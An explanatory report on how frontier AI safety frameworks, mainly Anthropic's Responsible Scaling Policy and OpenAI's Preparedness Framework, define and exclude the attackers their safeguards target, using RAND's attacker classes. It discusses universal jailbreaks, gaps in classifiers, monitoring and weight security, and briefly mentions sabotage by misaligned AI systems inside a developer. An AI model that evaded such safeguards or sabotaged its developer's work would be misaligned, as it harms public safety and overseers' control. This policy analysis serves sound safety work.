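# How frontier safety frameworks name and justify the attackers their safeguards target

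## What a safety framework says about attackers, and the terms it uses

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to write one, and four more have since joined them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

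These policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The first two involve a threat actor: a person, group or state programme that might use a model, or steal it, to cause severe harm. In principle, a developer could estimate how likely and how severe such an attack would be and set a limit on the resulting risk. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that such estimates are hard to make reliably. Developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes these as a proxy for risk. The proxy only works if developers have a particular attacker in mind, because clear instructions for growing a pathogen would help a student a great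 deal and a government laboratory perhaps not at all.

A reader of a framework can ask which attackers the developer means its safeguards to stop, which it leaves out, and whether its reasons for leaving them out are sound. The answers are often hard to get. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54% on the assessment, three times the current median. Vagueness about attackers is especially convenient for a developer, because no test can contradict a promise of "robust" safeguards if the developer never says which attackers they are meant to stop.

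Any account of what a framework says about attackers also applies to only one version of that document. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026.

### Where an attacker can appear

A developer can name an attacker in the capability threshold, in the safeguard standard and in an exclusion list.

The capability threshold describes whom the model would help. For biological weapons, most developers focus on people with little skill. The Forum describes an emerging consensus that a model crosses the critical threshold when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skill actors need. Some policies also cover more capable actors. In the excerpts METR collected, Microsoft assigns a high risk level to a model that helps a medium-skilled person with a known weapon or a PhD-level expert with a novel one.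 Meta has separate scenarios for well-resourced groups of highly skilled people.

A framework's safeguard standard describes the attackers its measures must withstand. Microsoft promises to protect its high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", and xAI claims its security is sufficient against "a motivated non-state actor". Both passages are about theft of the model.

An exclusion list describes the actors that a framework's measures need not withstand, who are called out of scope. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has an explicit list and gives a reason for it. Elsewhere, the reader has to infer the exclusion from a qualifier, such as Microsoft's "most" or xAI's "non-state".

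Suppose a developer publishes a framework that covers biological weapons. It requires stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help a person with an undergraduate biology degree make a known pathogen. The safeguards on the released model must withstand weeks of attempts by criminal groups. The company's protection against theft does not cover intelligence services that single it out. The framework therefore describes three different attackers, though a press office could summarize it as "we protect against biological misuse".

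The framework does not specify whether its safeguards target a state weapons laboratory whose staff open ordinary paid accounts. The staff are far more capable than the student described in the threshold, and they are not a criminal group. The exclusion does not apply to them either, because it concerns theft and they are stealing nothing. A careful reader should therefore not record the laboratory as either covered or excluded.

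The mismatch between student and gang, however, may be sensible. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so reliably across a whole domain of questions. Finding one takes skill, but copying one takes hardly any. If a capable group posts a universal jailbreak online, the biology student can use it, so a developer who worries about students has to build safeguards against people much better at defeating them. A universal jailbreak can also help with every step of a task, whereas a single answer that gets past the safeguards is of limited use to somebody who must get a dozen laboratory steps right.

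### Deployment safeguards and security safeguards

Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from a released model. They include training the model to refuse, classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers), monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the files that make up the model, from theft.

Deployment safeguards depend on security safeguards because, as METR points out, they work only as long as the developer keeps the weights securely in its own possession. RAND, an American research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief with the weights can run the model without restriction or monitoring, and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND estimates that the computing power costs under half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly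 750 words).

When a security standard excludes an attacker, it means only that the developer doesn't have to stop that attacker from stealing the weights. Whether the exclusion also applies to misuse of the released model depends on the reason for it. For example, the developer may have excluded a state's hackers because defending against them costs too much. That reason doesn't apply when the same state uses the model through a chat window, because its questions pass through the same classifiers as everyone else's.

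A developer may instead have excluded the state because the model would not help it much. This reason can also apply to theft. A stolen copy has no working safeguards, so a weapons programme that would gain little from the model without safeguards would gain little from a stolen copy, and no more from the released model. But evidence that a state gains little from the released model, with its refusals and classifiers in place, does not show how much a stolen copy would help it.

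A state that can steal a model's weights can avoid the deployment safeguards, so a developer that does not aim to secure the weights against such a state cannot promise to keep dangerous help from it entirely. The developer can still make a promise about the state's use of ordinary accounts, which is useful because theft is much more expensive and risky than using an account. The security and deployment standards therefore need to be read separately. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, lists excluded actors in its security standard but not in its deployment standard.

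### Describing an attacker

Labels such as "novice", "criminal" or "state" carry less information than they seem to. RAND notes that attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce size, infrastructure and prior access to the organisation. For deployment safeguards, a usable profile needs to cover the attacker's skill, money, people, time, access, persistence and aim.

An attacker may know virology but not how to get around a classifier, or know how to jailbreak a model but not how to use its answers. Money can fill either gap by buying equipment, advice, computing power and accounts. A larger group can try more prompts at once, or split a suspicious question into harmless-looking parts and submit them from separate accounts. The time attackers have matters most relative to how long the safeguard was tested. If outside testers spent forty hours trying to break a safeguard, the result is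 weak evidence of how it would hold up against a group that will spend a year.

Access ranges from a free public account, through a vetted customer for whom the developer has loosened the safeguards, to an employee. It also includes the ability to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on one's own examples. Anthropic's 2025 policy warns in a footnote that users could probably bypass or remove safeguards easily this way. Persistence is whether the attacker comes back after the developer closes an account or patches a jailbreak. It is easy to overlook because many safety tests end at the first success or failure, while a determined group starts again.

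An attacker's aim affects all their other characteristics. A fraudster who meets resistance will often move to an easier target, but a group set on a particular weapon may not. The aim also determines how much help the attacker needs, and therefore how many answers they have to get out of the model.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

For weight theft, RAND combined most of these features into one scale, drawing on interviews with about thirty experts. The scale has five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, each with a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, reprints the definitions and builds on them. The figures in the definitions are upper bounds, since each class covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the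 team described.

| Class | Team | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
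| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure and no access; for an insider, significant access and far fewer resources | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
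| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The wording of the matching security levels also weakens towards the top, and RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

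The classes describe operations, which makes them more exact than the word "state". RAND places the work of many leading state-sponsored groups in OC4 and estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest. The same government can also run a cheap, untargeted campaign that is no better than OC2. If a developer says it does not defend against states, an auditor should ask which of these operations it means. Each class's budget covers a single operation, and RAND warns that an additional attack costs a state much less than one built from scratch, because states reuse tools they have already paid for.

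Developers borrow this vocabulary. Google DeepMind states its recommended security in levels aligned with RAND's, and Magic, a smaller developer, says it bases its measures on the RAND report. Experts agree strongly about SL1 and SL2 but little about the highest levels. Some of RAND's interviewees thought SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

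The scale is only a loose fit for deployment safeguards. RAND excluded misuse of legitimate APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software queries a model. Team size, time and budget still apply well enough, but expertise does not, because RAND means expertise in breaking into systems. A malicious virologist working alone with $1,000 falls in OC1 or below, but may be more dangerous when using a chatbot than a team of ten hackers. A developer that claims its deployment safeguards stop "OC3 actors" would also have to state what those actors know about biology.

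### Uplift and marginal risk

Arguments about which attackers to exclude rely heavily on two further terms, uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is what an actor gains from the model beyond the tools it already has. Amazon's framework uses a version of this idea when it refers to help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

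In a hypothetical example, a student working from textbooks and web searches has a 0.1% chance of making a certain pathogen, and a 1% chance with a model's help. The model's uplift is 0.9 percentage points. If a rival's freely downloadable model would also have brought the student to 1%, the marginal risk of releasing the first model is about zero, though its uplift is still 0.9 points. If the rival's model didn't exist, the marginal risk would be the full 0.9 points.

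Uplift depends on the actor and on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Suppose a state programme with its own experts goes from a 60% chance of success to 61%. As a ratio, that is tiny compared with the student's tenfold gain, but in percentage points it is slightly larger. The claim that states gain little can therefore be true by ratio and false in percentage points, and neither measure includes how much worse a state's weapon might be.

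Claims about uplift and marginal risk need different evidence. Testing uplift means comparing people with and without the model. Testing marginal risk means comparing the model with its rivals, and the result can go out of date when a competitor tightens its safeguards. Usage is not settled, however. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) uses "heightened marginal risk" for a model that is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools, which is close to uplift in the sense above. A reader therefore needs to know the baseline before weighing a framework's claim about either one. Saying that a model adds no marginal risk compared with a search engine is a much stronger claim than saying it adds none compared with a competitor's equally dangerous model.

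## Reading Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for its attackers

Anthropic has changed the attackers in five of the eight revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The newest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and ends with a changelog that goes back to the first version. The changelog entry for version 3.0 describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a summary elsewhere, but does not mention that Anthropic had removed the lists of covered and excluded attackers. As of mid-2026, Anthropic's website offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, where the attackers changed most, so readers have to compare those texts themselves.

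| Version | In force from | Change to the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Starting point |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Clarifies which actors the ASL-3 Security Standard covers and which it does not |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold about helping "moderately resourced state programs" |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the scope lists with a three-column table; "state programs" become "expert-backed teams" |
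| 3.1 and 3.2 | April 2026 | None |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewrites the novel-weapons threshold around a "well-resourced team" |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | None, but revises the threshold at which state-backed users come into the table |

Version 2.0 also dropped one attacker, the outsider who uses distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. The 2023 policy had promised to protect models at the lower ASL-2 level against this. Anthropic removed the promise because, it said, no model kept at ASL-2 had reached a dangerous threshold, though it still considered distillation a concern for more capable models.

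Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), released in March, was the first version whose thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covered help to states. The existing threshold, CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The new one, CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams.

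The label is misleading, however. In the detailed definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model crosses CBRN-4 if it lets people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Those people could be a privately funded group of young biologists. A model that helped only the strongest state programmes would not cross the threshold, because they are already world-class.

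Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified. Its threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research also required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against weight theft by "state-level adversaries". It committed to defining the missing safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached these thresholds. In 2025, then, Anthropic's commitment to defend its weights against states depended on how capable its models became, but this changed in 2026.

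### The ASL-3 scope lists

Version 2.2 has the clearest statement of excluded attackers in any version of the policy. It applies to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is about theft of the weights, and it divides attackers as follows:

- **In scope:** hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
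- **Out of scope:** state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through novel attack chains or a compromised insider, and about ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attack chains from zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about).

The standard distinguishes attackers more by their methods than by whether they are states. It covers an intelligence service that scans the whole internet for badly configured servers, but not the same service once it singles out Anthropic. The executive summary of the same document describes the standard as protection against "non-state attackers", which is wrong, since the standard covers some state activity and leaves out some non-state groups. Anthropic doesn't name the ten or so excluded groups, so an outsider can't check whether a particular criminal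 syndicate is one of them.

Anthropic justifies both exclusions by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these actors' ability to do harm. The exclusions therefore depend on the model's capabilities and could stop being justified for a more capable model.

The entry for employees covers only those with no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process model weights, a group the policy calls a "basic" insider risk. A footnote excludes insiders whom a state has compromised and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have permanent access to these systems or can request temporary access. Because the distinction depends on access rather than skill, an average engineer who can request access is a sophisticated risk, while a gifted hacker in the sales department with no access is a basic one.

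Until May 2025 the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision and made it in the same month that it first applied ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. The changelog gives three reasons:

1. The danger behind CBRN-3 is large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a likelier route to that than theft.
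2. Few employees could steal the model, so they do not significantly affect the level of risk.
3. The danger behind the matching AI research threshold is sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which does not require theft.

The third reason is sound for the threshold it concerns, but the other two are weaker. Theft could still be likely even if a jailbreak is likelier. The number of potential thieves also matters less than what a thief does with the weights, because a single employee who posts them online gives large numbers of people a model without safeguards, which is the scenario Anthropic worries about. Of the attackers in RAND's OC3 class, ASL-3 security as of May 2025 covered cybercrime syndicates but not insiders with significant access.

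Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 still included measures against these employees, such as requiring several people to authorise access to the weights, planting fake weights to catch intruders, and simulating insider attacks. By excluding these insiders, Anthropic declined to claim that such controls would be enough to stop them.

### Whom the Deployment Standard covers

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard had no such lists. Anthropic had to show by red-teaming (having people attack its own safeguards) that threat actors "with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools, so an occasional dangerous answer would not have failed the test. The test covered only "generally accessible systems", and separate controls applied to versions with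 looser safeguards for trusted users. A footnote left open how many hours the testers should spend, what access they should have and what would count as a pass.

Anthropic never defined "realistic" for the Deployment Standard. It came closest in its rules for measuring what a model can do, where it assumed that attackers could use techniques within reach of a "moderately resourced group", without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. If the same assumption applied to the Deployment Standard, the standard would not cover a state team with its own purpose-built jailbreaking tools, but Anthropic does not make that connection.

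The threshold table in the same document describes both ASL-3 standards as protecting against misuse and weight theft by "non-state adversaries", which would put a state weapons laboratory that opens ordinary accounts outside the Deployment Standard as well. But the table is weak evidence about deployment, because its wording is unreliable even for security, where the list includes untargeted state programmes. The fairest reading is that in 2025 Anthropic did not promise to stop state users of the released model and gave no reason for leaving them out, since the reason it gave for the security list was about theft.

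### From lists to a table

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed both the scope lists and the standards that contained them. Anthropic kept "ASL-3" as the name for the protections on its existing models. For future models, it had found a fixed list of controls too rigid and preferred to set out what argument a developer should make and "what sorts of actors it should address". The actors therefore matter more in version 3 than before, but readers have to infer who is excluded by noting who goes unmentioned.

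The new policy centres on a table that lists each threshold alongside Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever its rivals do. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because it thinks a developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe. The thresholds no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons, only chemical and biological ones.

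In version 3.4 the table has four rows.

| Threshold | Whom the industry should stop | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individual users and "relatively small teams" | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Threat actors generally, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, on more use cases; advice to policymakers |
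| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | The AI system itself | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk |
| Automated research in key domains | Any user, "including those backed by top-tier states", and insiders with the most access | Ambitious security research, logging of AI development, stronger red-teaming, external review |

For known weapons, the person the model might help is the same as in CBRN-3, someone with a basic technical background. A developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gives no figure for "relatively small", so it is unclear whether a terrorist organisation with several hundred members counts.

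Anthropic's recommendations on theft cover only "opportunistic" thieves. In 2025 it used the same word for the attackers ASL-2 could withstand, while ASL-3 was meant to withstand organised crime. If ASL-3 still means what it did then, Anthropic's plan for protecting its own weights goes further than its recommendations to everyone else.

For novel weapons, version 3.0 described the beneficiaries as threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Version 3.3 replaced this with a "well-resourced team", and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars available and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. Anthropic adds that it means the sorts of teams that real-world threat actors could plausibly assemble.

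Anthropic also changed how much a model must help such a team to meet the threshold. In February 2026 it was enough for the model to "significantly help". Since May the model has to substitute for scarce expertise, so that the team could carry out the whole design and deployment of a weapon. With only the best AI models of 2023, this would require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic also reduced the damage the weapon must threaten, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level.

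A model might halve the time a funded team needs to develop a new pathogen but be unable to do the hardest design step. One could argue that such a model crossed the threshold under the February wording, but it does not under the May wording, because the team still needs its specialist. The May wording also covers weapons about as deadly as COVID-19, which the February wording left out. The revision therefore narrowed the threshold in one way and widened it in another. Anthropic says the new text better tracks the threat it is concerned about, but that does not establish which effect is larger.

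The rewrite also affects states. The threshold does not count help given to a government programme that employs one of the few hundred specialists, but a programme without one is much like the team in the footnote, and helping it is just as dangerous.

The automated research threshold covers models that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. This is the only row that names states, and the actors it covers are much stronger than those in the rows about weapons. A developer should argue that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument also has to cover malicious insiders with maximal access, up to the chief executive, including employees whom Anthropic had excluded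 in May 2025.

The policy makes an exception for a credible industry-wide safety regime. Under such a regime, Anthropic would measure security against the strongest plausible actors outside it, and developers inside it would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Who counts as an attacker would then depend partly on which organisations and governments had joined.

The recommended level of security also does not quite match the actors named in the same row. Anthropic suggests protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one level below the one RAND assigns to the strongest states' top-priority operations. A developer could meet the recommendation and still lose its weights to those states.

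### The gap between plan and recommendation

In the row on novel weapons, the industry recommendation is that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, or to cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more use cases, "covering the most likely vectors". It will also identify the most concerning routes to such weapons, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and share this with policymakers.

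The plan broadens the safeguards but does not commit Anthropic to making them harder to break. Even if a classifier screens questions about twenty dangerous techniques rather than ten, a team with millions of dollars can still spend months looking for a jailbreak that defeats it. The phrase "at least as strong" allows Anthropic to exceed ASL-3, but an auditor could hold the company only to ASL-3.

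Anthropic's wording supports this reading. Anthropic says it expects to continuously meet the recommendation for known weapons and for misaligned AI systems, though it cannot guarantee this. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. For automated research, it expects "to lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk, which it could do without meeting the recommendation.

An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic would commit to doing more. If it had a clear lead, it would delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations. If all its relevant competitors could already make such an argument, it would delay until it had reduced risk as much as they had. Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those past the automated-research threshold. A model past only the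 novel-weapons threshold would trigger neither, though Anthropic says it might pause anyway. The third promise is not limited to highly capable models. If a competitor adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match or beat it, but would not necessarily delay anything.

Defending against state users is mainly a future aim in Anthropic's own plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that this could help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors with large teams". It marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it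 had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Beating the bounty participants improves testing, since the company can find and fix more holes itself. But the comparison was with volunteers seeking rewards, so it doesn't show how the classifiers would fare against a salaried state team.

### No row for cyberattacks

The table has no row for users who want help with hacking. Version 2.2 did list "Cyber Operations", meaning the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, among the capabilities Anthropic was still investigating. It named no attacker. Anthropic proposed to work out a threshold and safeguards in a later version, but neither version 3.0 nor 3.4 includes the threshold.

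As a result, the current policy covers hackers who might steal the model but not hackers who might use it. Anthropic explains that the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that other rules, such as its Usage Policy, cover other concerns. The missing row is therefore not evidence that Claude lacks cyber safeguards, but readers cannot learn from the Responsible Scaling Policy whether those safeguards aim to stop a lone criminal, a ransomware gang or an intelligence service.

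### Where the models stand

Anthropic publishes its judgements about chemical and biological weapons in the system cards that accompany new models and in periodic risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The report labels the two weapons rows chemical and biological (CB) threat models 1 and 2.

For known weapons (CB-1), Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge and kept it under ASL-3 protections. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". A model under ASL-3 has not necessarily crossed the threshold, because the 2025 policy also required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 when it could not rule that out.

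On novel weapons (CB-2), Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors, nor give novices enough help to develop such weapons. It called the risk low "but with substantial uncertainty". The only current measure it listed against this threat was monitoring the model's capabilities, with classifiers as a possible later measure. Opus 4.6's existing classifiers covered known weapons.

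Anthropic made that judgement under the February wording of the threshold, which it rewrote in May, and it has since released newer models. Anyone citing CB-2 for a later Claude model needs the judgement on that model and needs to know which wording Anthropic applied.

Events have moved faster on the automated-research threshold, whose row includes state-backed users. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, puts that model below the threshold, with the caveat that the assessment is uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts the threshold as met if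 Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

By Anthropic's account, then, the industry ought now to be able to argue that even users backed by top-tier states will get no significant help towards a catastrophe. Anthropic itself has committed to the measures listed in the middle column. It is harder to determine whether its promises to delay also apply, because they depend on whether it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, and on how its rivals compare.

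On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause keeps new models from state-backed customers along with the rest of the public, but it does not protect the weights of models Anthropic has already trained. Anthropic's prospectus also discusses possible policy updates to keep humans in control of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, so the policy's July 2026 wording may not last long.

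## Reading OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for its attackers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no list of excluded attackers like the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy. Readers have to infer which attackers its safeguards target from its thresholds, its descriptions of risk and a few examples in an appendix. This second version of the framework is dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still rating models against its levels in November 2026.

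The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented ones.

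### The actors in the thresholds

The first two areas involve human attackers.

| Threshold | OpenAI's wording | Actor named |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | The model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so that it "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Novice |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | The model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, once connected to tools and equipment, can carry out "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a biological threat, whether regulated or novel, "without human intervention" | Expert in the first case, none in the second |
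| Cybersecurity, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or by taking over "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | None |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | With tools, the model can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from nothing more than a broad goal | None |

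OpenAI's standard for a "highly dangerous" novel threat is a new agent as dangerous as the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A agents, which spread easily and kill many of the people they infect.

The High biological threshold covers novices who make known weapons, and the Critical threshold covers experts who make new ones. Neither covers experts who get a great deal of help with a known weapon, such as those in a government laboratory using a model to produce a known pathogen faster. A model that helped experts that much would probably also help novices enough to reach High, and its safeguards would then apply to the laboratory too. But OpenAI would have built and tested those safeguards with novices in mind.

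The cyber thresholds don't name an attacker. This makes sense at Critical, because if a model can carry out an attack from a broad goal, the attacker's skill hardly matters and anybody with access and a motive is a threat. It makes less sense at High, because a model that removes bottlenecks to "scaling" operations mainly helps people who already have operations to scale. OpenAI seems to have such people in mind, since its appendix gives "professional hackers automating and scaling cyberattacks" as an example of malicious users, a description that fits both a ransomware gang and a military hacking unit.

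*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critique of the second version, calls the cyber High threshold "pretty vague". It also objects to the word "automating", because a model might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. Such a model would be most useful to skilled teams, and it might not count as High under the threshold's wording.

### The 2021 baseline and the 2023 version

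OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. Because this baseline is fixed, better public chatbots don't reduce a new model's measured uplift. In its 2025 deployment standard, Anthropic instead compared its model with other available tools, which improve every year.

The year 2021 also appears in one of OpenAI's tests for whether to track a risk. The risk must be "net new", meaning that the outcome was not achievable with tools from around 2021 at that scale, for that cost or "by that threat actor". For a state that already had a biological weapons programme in 2021, making a known agent is not a new outcome. The test therefore gives a reason to leave such states out of the High threshold, although OpenAI never draws that conclusion. The same reason would not apply to Critical cyber capabilities.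 The strongest states could find zero-day vulnerabilities in 2021, but they needed scarce specialists, and a model that could do this across many hardened systems without a person would change both the scale and the cost.

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), appeared on 18 December 2023. It had four levels, and OpenAI dropped the lower two, low and medium, in 2025 because they played no part in its practical work. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research. The second version's change log has twelve entries, none about a change in the actors.

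One entry does affect how seriously OpenAI takes attackers. Under the first version, OpenAI checked safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model. It now calls this approach flawed. Refusing a standard test question shows only that the model refuses people who ask plainly, which an attacker has no reason to do.

OpenAI's explanation for moving nuclear weapons to a different category is also relevant to state attackers. OpenAI points out that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that a company cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The physical barriers are much lower for a government with a nuclear industry than for a terrorist group, but OpenAI does not discuss this difference. It still expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and promises to work on them with US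 national security officials.

### When safeguards count as sufficient

For each release of a model at High or above, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways severe harm could occur, chooses safeguards against each, and decides how to measure whether they work. Staff compile the results in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

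For malicious users, OpenAI has to cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, OpenAI will stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get access will not use the model in a way that poses a risk of severe harm.

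Each claim depends on a different fact about the attacker. The robustness claim depends on the attacker's skill and persistence, the monitoring claim on whether they can hide, and the trust-based access claim on whether they can pass as someone else.

The framework comes closest to describing its attackers in measurable terms in its list of possible tests. For robustness, OpenAI suggests red-teaming that identifies "success per resources", and it proposes the same measure for testers who try to open many accounts without detection. If, for example, two specialists needed 300 hours to find a working jailbreak, a reader could compare that with the budget of a criminal group or a state and decide which of them the safeguard would stop. But OpenAI sets no minimum number of hours or dollars, and it describes all of these tests as illustrations. The critique of the second version likewise finds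 it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

The critique nevertheless expresses relatively little concern about misuse, arguing that a developer can withdraw a model it serves through an API and that somebody will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. This argument is good for careless criminals but weaker for intelligence services, which are practised at staying unnoticed. It also assumes that harm grows gradually, but the first visible sign of misuse could be a successful biological attack.

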